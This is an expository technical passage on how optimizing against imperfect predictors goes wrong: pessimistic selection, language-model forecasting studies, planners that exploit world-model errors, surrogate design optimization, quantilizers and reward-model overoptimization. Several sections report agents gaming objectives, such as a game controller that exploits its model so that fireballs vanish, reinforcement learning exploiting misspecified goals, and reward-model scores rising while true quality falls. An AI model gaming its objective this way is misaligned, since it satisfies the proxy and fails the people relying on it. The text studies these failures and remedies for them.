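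### Pessimism

If the developer has only a fixed set of data, or a trial could do serious harm, exploration may not be possible. The standard approach is then to rank actions by a lower confidence bound. With $V_a$ and $\mu_a$ again standing for the estimated and true expected utility of action $a$, the pessimistic rule takes

$$s=\arg\max_a\,(V_a-\Gamma_a)$$

The penalty $\Gamma_a$ has to be large enough that, with high probability, $|V_a-\mu_a|\le\Gamma_a$ for every action at once. Rarely tried actions therefore get large penalties.

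Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a guarantee for this rule. For a single decision, the proof takes one line. If $b$ is the truly best action and the penalties are large enough, then

$$\mu_b-\mu_s\;\le\;(V_b+\Gamma_b)-(V_s-\Gamma_s)\;\le\;(V_b+\Gamma_b)-(V_b-\Gamma_b)=2\Gamma_b$$

The second inequality holds because $s$ has the highest lower bound. The limit on the loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best action, even though the decision maker doesn't know which action that is. For the ordinary argmax rule, the same reasoning gives a limit of $\Gamma_b+\Gamma_s$. This limit can be very large, since the rule may have selected $s$ because its estimate is based on little data.

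Suppose the best action has a true value of 1 and has been tried 100 times, while 50 other actions have a true value of 0 and have been tried once each. Each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The argmax rule will almost certainly pick a poor action, because at least one of the 50 will have a higher average than the best action. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty of $3/\sqrt{n_a}$ from the average of an action with $n_a$ trials, so the best action loses only 0.3 and each poor action loses 3. This rule picks a poor action less than 1% of the time.

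Jin and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions by adding up the penalties along the best policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the data cover that path well enough, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded sequences. The proof holds for almost any way of choosing actions during data collection, but it assumes that what happened next depended only on the recorded situation and action, which rules out hidden confounding.

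Later work has refined the result. According to *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021), Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed lower confidence bounds for problems with finitely many situations and partial coverage, and Xie and colleagues tightened Jin and colleagues' guarantee for linear problems. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear models. Some robot planners use similar penalties in their search.

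But pessimism also passes over good new actions. In the table above, B's lower bound is only 0.55 after five successes in five trials, so the pessimistic rule still selects A. If B succeeded at its true rate of 70%, it would need about 83 trials before its lower bound exceeded A's, and those trials will never happen because the rule keeps selecting A. Twice B's margin is about 0.89, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.89, which excludes almost no possible outcome.

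Which approach to use therefore depends on whether the system can learn from its next decisions. When it makes a single choice from fixed data, pessimism protects against estimates that are high by luck, but it doesn't prevent lock-in over many decisions. Banihashem and colleagues proved that both slightly and extremely pessimistic choosers get stuck at least about as easily as choosers that follow the ordinary rule.

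### How accurate are language models on conditional questions?

A language model might partly make up for poor coverage, because its training text describes many more actions than any one organization's records do. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asks GPT-3.5 how a loan would have turned out at an interest rate that the lender didn't charge. One of its two checks compares the model's predictions with the outcomes of real loans, so it covers only the rates that lenders did charge.

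Few studies score language models on questions such as "If the government adopts this policy, will unemployment fall?" If the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody can score the forecast. If it does, researchers can see whether unemployment fell, but not what would have happened without the policy. Randomized experiments avoid this difficulty because some people receive the treatment and others don't.

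The closest available test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which used economics studies, nearly all of them randomized. Six models forecast the effects from the studies' plans, without internet access. The paper scored them on 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May.

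| Forecast for the papers released since May | Mean squared error, in squared standard deviations of the outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. Because most of the effects were also small, comparing Astra with the simple forecasts is more informative. Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than that of the better simple forecast.

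The models also gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 contained it 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a pessimistic rule could set larger penalties for actions with wider ranges. Picking the top 10% of treatments by the upper end of the range, instead of by the average forecast, would replace 21% to 40% of the selections.

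However, researchers had considered these treatments worth testing and had described them in detail. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. The results are weaker evidence about unusual actions that nobody has tried, or about policies that can't be randomized.

A test on machine learning experiments is closer to the argmax rule, because the forecasts are for competing ideas. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores. The researchers ran every change, including those a forecast-based rule would have rejected.

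| Model | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) | Correct direction | Estimated share of the best idea's gain from picking the top forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is $\sqrt{R^2}$, which Bansal and colleagues derive from a simple model with normally distributed scores. Both gains are measured from the average idea. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

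Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since Opus's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But someone choosing an idea knows the prediction and wants to know the result. Regressing actual change on predicted change gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. The ideas with the highest forecasts would therefore tend to fall short of those forecasts, even though the model underestimated the changes that turned out to be large.

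Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not correct its errors. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies, in 8,000 trials. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, and taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised this by less than one percentage point. Accuracy was only 69.3% on questions about whether an outcome rose, fell or didn't change significantly, with GPT-5.2 scoring 94.3% and GPT-4.1 scoring 51.7%. In one well-known study, fines for picking children up late from daycare made parents late more often, and the models got this right only 39% of the time. The findings were probably in the training data, so this tests reasoning about known results more than forecasting.

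Asking about each action separately can also produce inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two should add up to 1, but the average squared discrepancy was 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. A second model, trained to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, reduced the squared discrepancy by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers until they were consistent, without using the reasoning, improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues didn't test conditional questions, but gaps of that size could easily change which of two similar actions has the higher forecast.

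## Planners that find the errors of a learned model

A planner that generates its own candidates can keep searching until it finds a plan whose outcome the predictor forecasts incorrectly, which researchers call model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a search within an imperfect model can find transitions that the model predicts incorrectly and use them to reach high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment. The optimizer's curse arises even in a single choice from a fixed list, but an iterative search can do more damage because it also uses the forecasts to choose which plans to evaluate next.

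### How the cross-entropy method leaves the data behind

The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples action sequences and shifts its sampling toward those with the best forecasts. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used CEM to sample 300 sequences per round, drawing each number in a sequence from its own normal distribution. After each round, the planner selects the 30 sequences whose predicted final states are closest to the goal and sets the mean and spread of each distribution to match theirs. After 30 rounds, it returns the means of the last distributions as its plan.

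The predicted cost of a sequence $a$ is its true cost plus the model's error:

$$\hat c(a)=c(a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

A sequence can rank in the top 30 because its true cost is low or because the model underestimates its cost. In both cases, the next batch contains more sequences like it.

Suppose a plan consists of ten numbers, each initially drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model forecasts that the result improves steadily as their sum rises. If the planner draws 9,000 plans from these initial distributions and picks the best, its ten numbers average about 1.2. Thirty rounds of CEM also evaluate 9,000 plans, but the numbers in the final plan average about 9.5. If the training data contained only actions between −3 and 3, the best plan from the single draw would stay mostly within that range, while CEM's final plan would be far outside it. Real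 forecasts rarely keep improving at a constant rate, so the drift is usually smaller.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the damage that model errors can do when a planner chooses from a fixed list of $N$ candidates. If the errors average zero, are independent of the true costs and have a typical size of $\sigma$, the chosen candidate's true cost is on average at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the lowest on the list. For 9,000 candidates, that is about $8.5\sigma$. The proof requires that the list not depend on the errors, so it doesn't cover CEM, whose later candidates depend on the errors in earlier rounds.

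Ordinary training does little to stop planners from finding a model's errors. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for predicting recorded futures accurately, but a planner needs it to rank unrecorded futures correctly. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that nothing keeps a planner near the recorded actions or states if it minimizes only the predicted distance to the goal.

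### A game agent trained inside its own model

An early example is *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for a video game where monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model on them to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a controller to maximize its survival time inside the model.

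In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Fireballs in the real game don't disappear in response to the player's movements. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, notes that the controller also had access to the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

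The model outputs a distribution over next states, and a temperature setting controls how random the samples from it are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

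At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the model but no better than random play in the game. At that setting, the model's monsters failed to shoot whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature made the model more random and its errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the model too difficult to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber couldn't tell from the scores in the model which temperature was best, so they had to test the controllers in the real game.

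### Longer searches that lose working plans

Tian and colleagues looked for the same problem in recent, publicly released world models. In the main task, Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The researchers tested CEM on 148 problems, using a model called DINO-WM for its predictions. After every round of the search, they ran the current plan in a simulator from the starting position and compared its true cost with the predicted one.

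The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. When the search was extended to 60 rounds, it fell to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after round 11. CEM had a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, or 82%, at some point. But it found and lost these plans at different times, so stopping every search after the same number of rounds could solve at most 56% of the problems.

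The final plan failed on 64 of those 122 problems. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52%, the adversarial rate, by analogy with images optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. In all 61 of the Wall cases they could compare, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan.

They repeated the test with other tasks, two more world models and a second planner. This planner, MPPI, averages the candidates and gives more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

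| Task | Planner and world model | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
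| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen setups lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost 8% or less, so a long search did little harm there. Some of those small losses may not come from exploitation, since a plan that barely reaches the goal in one round can narrowly miss it in the next.

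The Wall results also stem from an error in the released training data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model therefore learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose to 0.82 and the share lost fell to 5%, so the 52% is not typical of a model trained on sound data. But the model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so the usual check would not have revealed the fault. Tian and colleagues don't trace the losses on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, or on Reacher to any mistake in the data.

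One remedy is to clip every action to the range in the training data. Clipping reduced the share lost on Wall from 52% to 37%, but on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the share stayed at 16%. The failing plans on Cube mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

The researchers also tried to detect the failing plans without running them. They measured each detection score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, so guessing gives 0.5.

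| Detection score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted final state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the planned actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these is reliable. The planner has already selected plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal, so a failing plan's predicted final state looks as realistic as a working plan's.

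The model's errors also matter more as the search continues. Tian and colleagues ran 50 candidates from a single round on Wall to compare their predicted and true costs. After 10 rounds, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did.

### Failures that come from too little search

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the environment's true dynamics and kept the same search. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse than with the learned model.

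Jia and colleagues developed a test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. They take a plan that is known to work and compute its predicted cost. If that cost is lower than that of every candidate recorded during the search, the planner would have chosen the plan if it had tried it. Otherwise, the model predicted a cost at least as low for a candidate that failed.

| Task, with DINO-WM | Failures of CEM | Failures where the known solution had the lowest predicted cost |
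|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 34 | 29 |
| Wall | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot manipulation) | 67 | 0 |

The Wall result and Tian and colleagues' finding can both be right, though they may seem to contradict each other. A search can replace a working plan with a failing one that the model rates higher, and still miss another working plan that the model would have rated higher than either.

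A larger search does not always solve more tasks. With four times as many candidates, CEM solved 70 of 96 PushT problems instead of 62. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but CEM solved 43 tasks instead of 45. With JEPA-WM, the number of Metaworld tasks solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

A worse model can shift a task's failures from one kind to the other. Jia and colleagues stored the PushT predictor's parameters with 6 bits each and left everything else unchanged. On 32 development problems, the share of failures in which DINO-WM preferred a bad candidate rose from 22% to 80%.

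Whether a planner finds the model's errors also depends on how it searches. Gradient-based planning computes how the predicted cost changes with each action and adjusts all the actions in the direction that lowers it fastest. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with CEM on 50 new trajectories in the PointMaze task. The gap between true and predicted cost grew during the gradient search but was close to zero for CEM. CEM's small gap may reflect the task as much as the search method, since Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems on PointMaze.

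Short plans and frequent replanning can help too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, and suggested that its short plans and frequent replanning were the likely reason.

### Can any imperfect model be safe to search?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of exploitation based on how a model ranks policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with later rewards discounted, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

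$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

The main theorem shows that such reversals are almost unavoidable in any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently similar ones, where policies can choose actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or when every policy has the same value in the model or in the environment.

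The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change improves the policy in reality but worsens it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical. The theorem also holds if the search is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. Even a short list of policies can contain a reversed pair, as the paper shows with a counterexample.

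But a reversal may lose very little value, for example if the two policies are worth 10 and 9.99. It may also involve two poor policies while the model still identifies the best one. Among policies whose true value is within 0.01 of the best, a reversal loses at most 0.01.

The paper therefore also defines a stricter condition, which counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the environment and the model. Whether such large reversals can occur depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Let $\delta$ be the model's worst error about the next state, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is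 possible if the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and an error of 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about ten times as far, requires reducing the model's error by a factor of 100, to 0.0001.

Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy with the highest estimated value can therefore be worse than the best policy by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example with 11 steps, that is a loss of up to 2 out of a maximum total reward of 11. A planner that looks further ahead may still do well, because the formula assumes the worst case. The formula is also hard to apply, since $\delta$ is the largest error over all situations and actions, including those that the training data don't cover. The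 theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot with continuous movements.

### Designs optimized against a surrogate

Engineers face the same problem when they use a surrogate, a model that predicts how well a design will perform, to search for the best wing shape, molecule or material. In offline optimization, they have a fixed set of tested designs and can't test new ones during the search. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as the data's poor coverage of the best designs, which can send the search into regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

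In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models, an influential response to this problem. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes them as surrogates that learn a lower bound on a design's performance, to avoid overestimating unfamiliar designs. In 2022, Trabucco and colleagues introduced Design-Bench, a collection of benchmarks for offline optimization.

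One can also restrict the search and leave the surrogate unchanged. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each wing shape is from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data, and excludes shapes beyond a fixed limit. Another method, DEMO, moves proposed designs back toward the data. Inverse methods learn to generate designs directly from a desired score, without searching a surrogate.

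Another line of work trains the surrogate to rank designs correctly rather than predict their exact scores. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) called for this change, and *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) also takes a ranking perspective. Ma and Zhao (2026) give a theoretical reason for it in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. A surrogate's pick is within a given tolerance of the best design in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never misorders two designs whose true values differ by more than that tolerance.

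Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can explain nearly all the variance in performance and still pick the worst design. If it badly overestimates a share $p$ of all designs, the chance that it picks one of them from $N$ random designs can be as high as $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 1\%$ and $N = 100$, this chance is 63%.

They tested surrogates on three tasks where they knew every design's true performance. In one task, the designs were settings for a classifier, and two surrogates built by the same method each overestimated the performance of about 25% of random settings by more than the tolerance. When the surrogates picked from pools of 1,000 settings, one never overestimated its pick by that much, and the other always did. Many other surrogates became safer as the pools grew. So a large search doesn't always find harmful errors, and a test on random designs may not show whether it will find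 them.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the designs that the surrogate picks. An engineer draws a pool of designs, lets the surrogate choose one, measures its true performance, and repeats this with new pools. If 300 picks in a row turn out well, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. On a benchmark of 15,625 neural network designs, a test based on picks from 120 pools had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how much performance was lost by using the surrogates' choices. The rank correlation for the surrogates' $R^2$ was 0.33.

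Conservative surrogates need the same test. Ma and Zhao trained two with the same settings. One was reliable, but the other overestimated the chosen design by more than the tolerance in 30% of pools of 100 designs. Because the pools were random samples, these results don't show what happens when an iterative search creates new designs to raise the surrogate's predictions.

### Repairing the planner

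Tian and colleagues' fix, the round-trip check, compares a plan with the model's prediction for it. They trained a small network to infer the actions between two consecutive states. If the actions inferred from the predicted states differ from the planned ones, the prediction doesn't fit the plan.

The world models in these tests predict only one state for every five actions, and many sequences lead to the same state. For example, moving one step left and then three steps right ends in the same place as moving three steps right and then one step left. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. The planner then minimizes

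$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,r(a)$$

where $r(a)$ is the average squared difference between the planned and inferred sums, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This favors a working plan over a failing one if the difference between their penalties is larger than the model's mistaken preference for the failing plan.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
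| CEM with clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CEM stopped at its best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The check nearly doubled the success rate on Wall, even though the training data still contained the wrong positions. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The advantage was smaller when the agent could replan. Under the released replanning procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM's success rate was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it, but with replanning on Cube, the check raised the success rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

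In the six setups that had lost few solved problems, the check did not significantly improve results. On PushT with JEPA-WM, the success rate fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Developers would therefore need to measure the adversarial rate before deciding whether to use the check.

A more common repair is to train an ensemble of several predictors and penalize disagreement among them, which is a form of pessimism. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also uses estimates of the model's uncertainty to limit exploitation in robot learning. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, and success rose to 0.61. This fell short of the round-trip check, probably because predictors trained on the same wrong positions can agree on the same mistake.

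### Retraining the model

When a planner keeps finding plans that the model gets wrong, one possible remedy is to add those plans to the training data. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with gradient-based planning, running the planner's proposals in a simulator and training the model on the recorded outcomes. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall.

They had more success with adversarial fine-tuning, which makes small changes to the recorded states and actions that increase the model's error as much as possible. If $z$ is the current state in the model's numerical form, $z'$ the next state and $f$ the predictor, the training objective is

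$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f(z+\delta_z,\;a+\delta_a)-z'\big\|^2\Big]$$

with limits on the size of the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$. The model has to predict the original next state despite the changes, so its predictions vary more smoothly with the actions. This removes many of the false low points where a gradient search can get stuck. It also doesn't require a simulator, because the method only alters existing records.

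| Success rate | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based planning, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| After retraining on the planner's proposals | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause of the gap between predicted and true cost, since retraining on the proposals didn't reduce it. Their conclusion applies to gradient search, which depends on how smoothly the predictions change. Tian and colleagues greatly improved CEM on Wall just by correcting the data. In adversarial fine-tuning, changes that are too large make the planner worse.

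When a model can't rank plans reliably, it may be better not to use it to choose among them. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 most similar segments from recorded demonstrations. Carrying out the average of the 30 solved 127 tasks, while using a world model to choose among them solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. The retrieval relied on the intended final position of the robot's hand, and without it the average solved only 13. On PushT, where the model is more accurate and the path has to be precise, averaging solved only 44 of 96 problems, while using the demonstrations as starting candidates for CEM solved 80.

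## Choosing less sharply than by the maximum

A developer who can't remove a predictor's errors can still change the rule for choosing actions from its forecasts. Under the argmax rule, one large overestimate can decide the choice. Softer rules give several actions some probability of being chosen, or keep the choice close to a reference policy. A reference policy is a source of actions that people already have some reason to trust, such as the past decisions of skilled operators or a model that imitates them.

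### Four softer rules

Write $D(a)$ for the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$, and $V_a$ again for the action's forecast expected utility.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest forecast. Developers often use it with language models, where one model writes $n$ answers to a question and a second model scores them.

Softmax choice takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda V_a}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule favors high forecasts. At $\lambda=0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches argmax. In the frost example, the totals were 68 for doing nothing, 77 for sprinklers and 74.8 for heaters. With $\lambda=0.5$, the grower would have a 74% chance of running sprinklers, a 25% chance of lighting heaters and a 1% chance of doing nothing. *Inference-Time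 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also studies a combination called soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ actions and applies softmax to those.

Penalized choice subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as the new policy concentrates on actions that the reference policy rarely takes:

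$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}$$

The rule uses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $\sum_a\pi(a)V_a-\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)$. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{D(a)\,e^{\lambda V_a}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into $\frac1\lambda\big(\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. If the reference policy takes all actions equally often, the result is ordinary softmax choice. With a language model, computing $Z$ would mean scoring every possible answer. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-$n$ sampling with a random $n$ comes very close to the same solution.

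Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It ranks actions by forecast and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their probabilities under the reference policy add up to a chosen fraction $q$. If the last action's probability would push the total above $q$, only the part needed to reach $q$ counts. The quantilizer then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

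### The quantilizer's bound

Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. The rule divides the probability of each action it keeps by $q$ and sets the others to zero, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ causes, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the reference policy, however bad the forecasts are. This is the earlier coverage inequality, except that the design now limits the ratio between the two frequencies.

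Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$. It can take an action $a$ only if $a$ is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,D(a)$. Penalized choice has no such bound, because it depends on how high a forecast is and not only on its rank.

Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that the predictor rates highest, and all the other plans have equal forecasts.

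| Rule | Chance of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| Argmax over all plans | Certain |
| Best of 100 plans | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Penalized choice with $\lambda=1$, disaster's forecast 5 units above the rest | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, 10 units above | 1 in 46 |
| The same, 20 units above | 99.8% |

Taylor also proved that, within limits, no other rule can give a better guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result by splitting an action's true value into the stated utility and a hidden part that the utility misses. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the reference policy's true value by $k$ on average, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average stated utility minus $k/q$. When the stated utilities under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean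 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k=0.01$, the guarantee changes with $q$ as follows.

| Fraction $q$ | Average stated utility | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Reducing $q$ below about 0.03 adds little stated utility but greatly increases the possible hidden loss.

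The guarantee disappears if hidden parts can be large gains as well as large losses. For example, half of the reference policy's actions might have hidden gains of 1,000 and the other half hidden losses of 1,000. The average hidden loss is zero, but the quantilizer might choose only from the half with losses. Carey shows that in such cases only copying the reference policy keeps a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the stated goal differs from the real one. In one, a hopping robot gets reward for leaning forward, although the real goal is to move forward without falling. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the top-ranked human demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule the theorem covers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the stated goal in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than it on the real goal. But only one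 quantilizer, in the hopping game, clearly did better than imitating all the demonstrations, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that decides where to stay based on reward readings, some of which are false. An agent that goes to the highest reading may stay at a false one forever. A quantilizing agent instead picks at random among the places whose readings reach a cutoff. With one false reading among 100 places, the paper's formula sets the cutoff at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ten places reach it, the agent picks the false one at most 10% of the time.

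### Stronger selection by a learned reward model

A reward model scores an answer by predicting how much people would approve of it. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes as such scores are used to select answers more and more strongly. Because human ratings are expensive, they took the "true" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to select the answers.

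The true score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in true score under best-of-$n$ sampling followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning showed the same rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Adding a KL penalty to it had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early.

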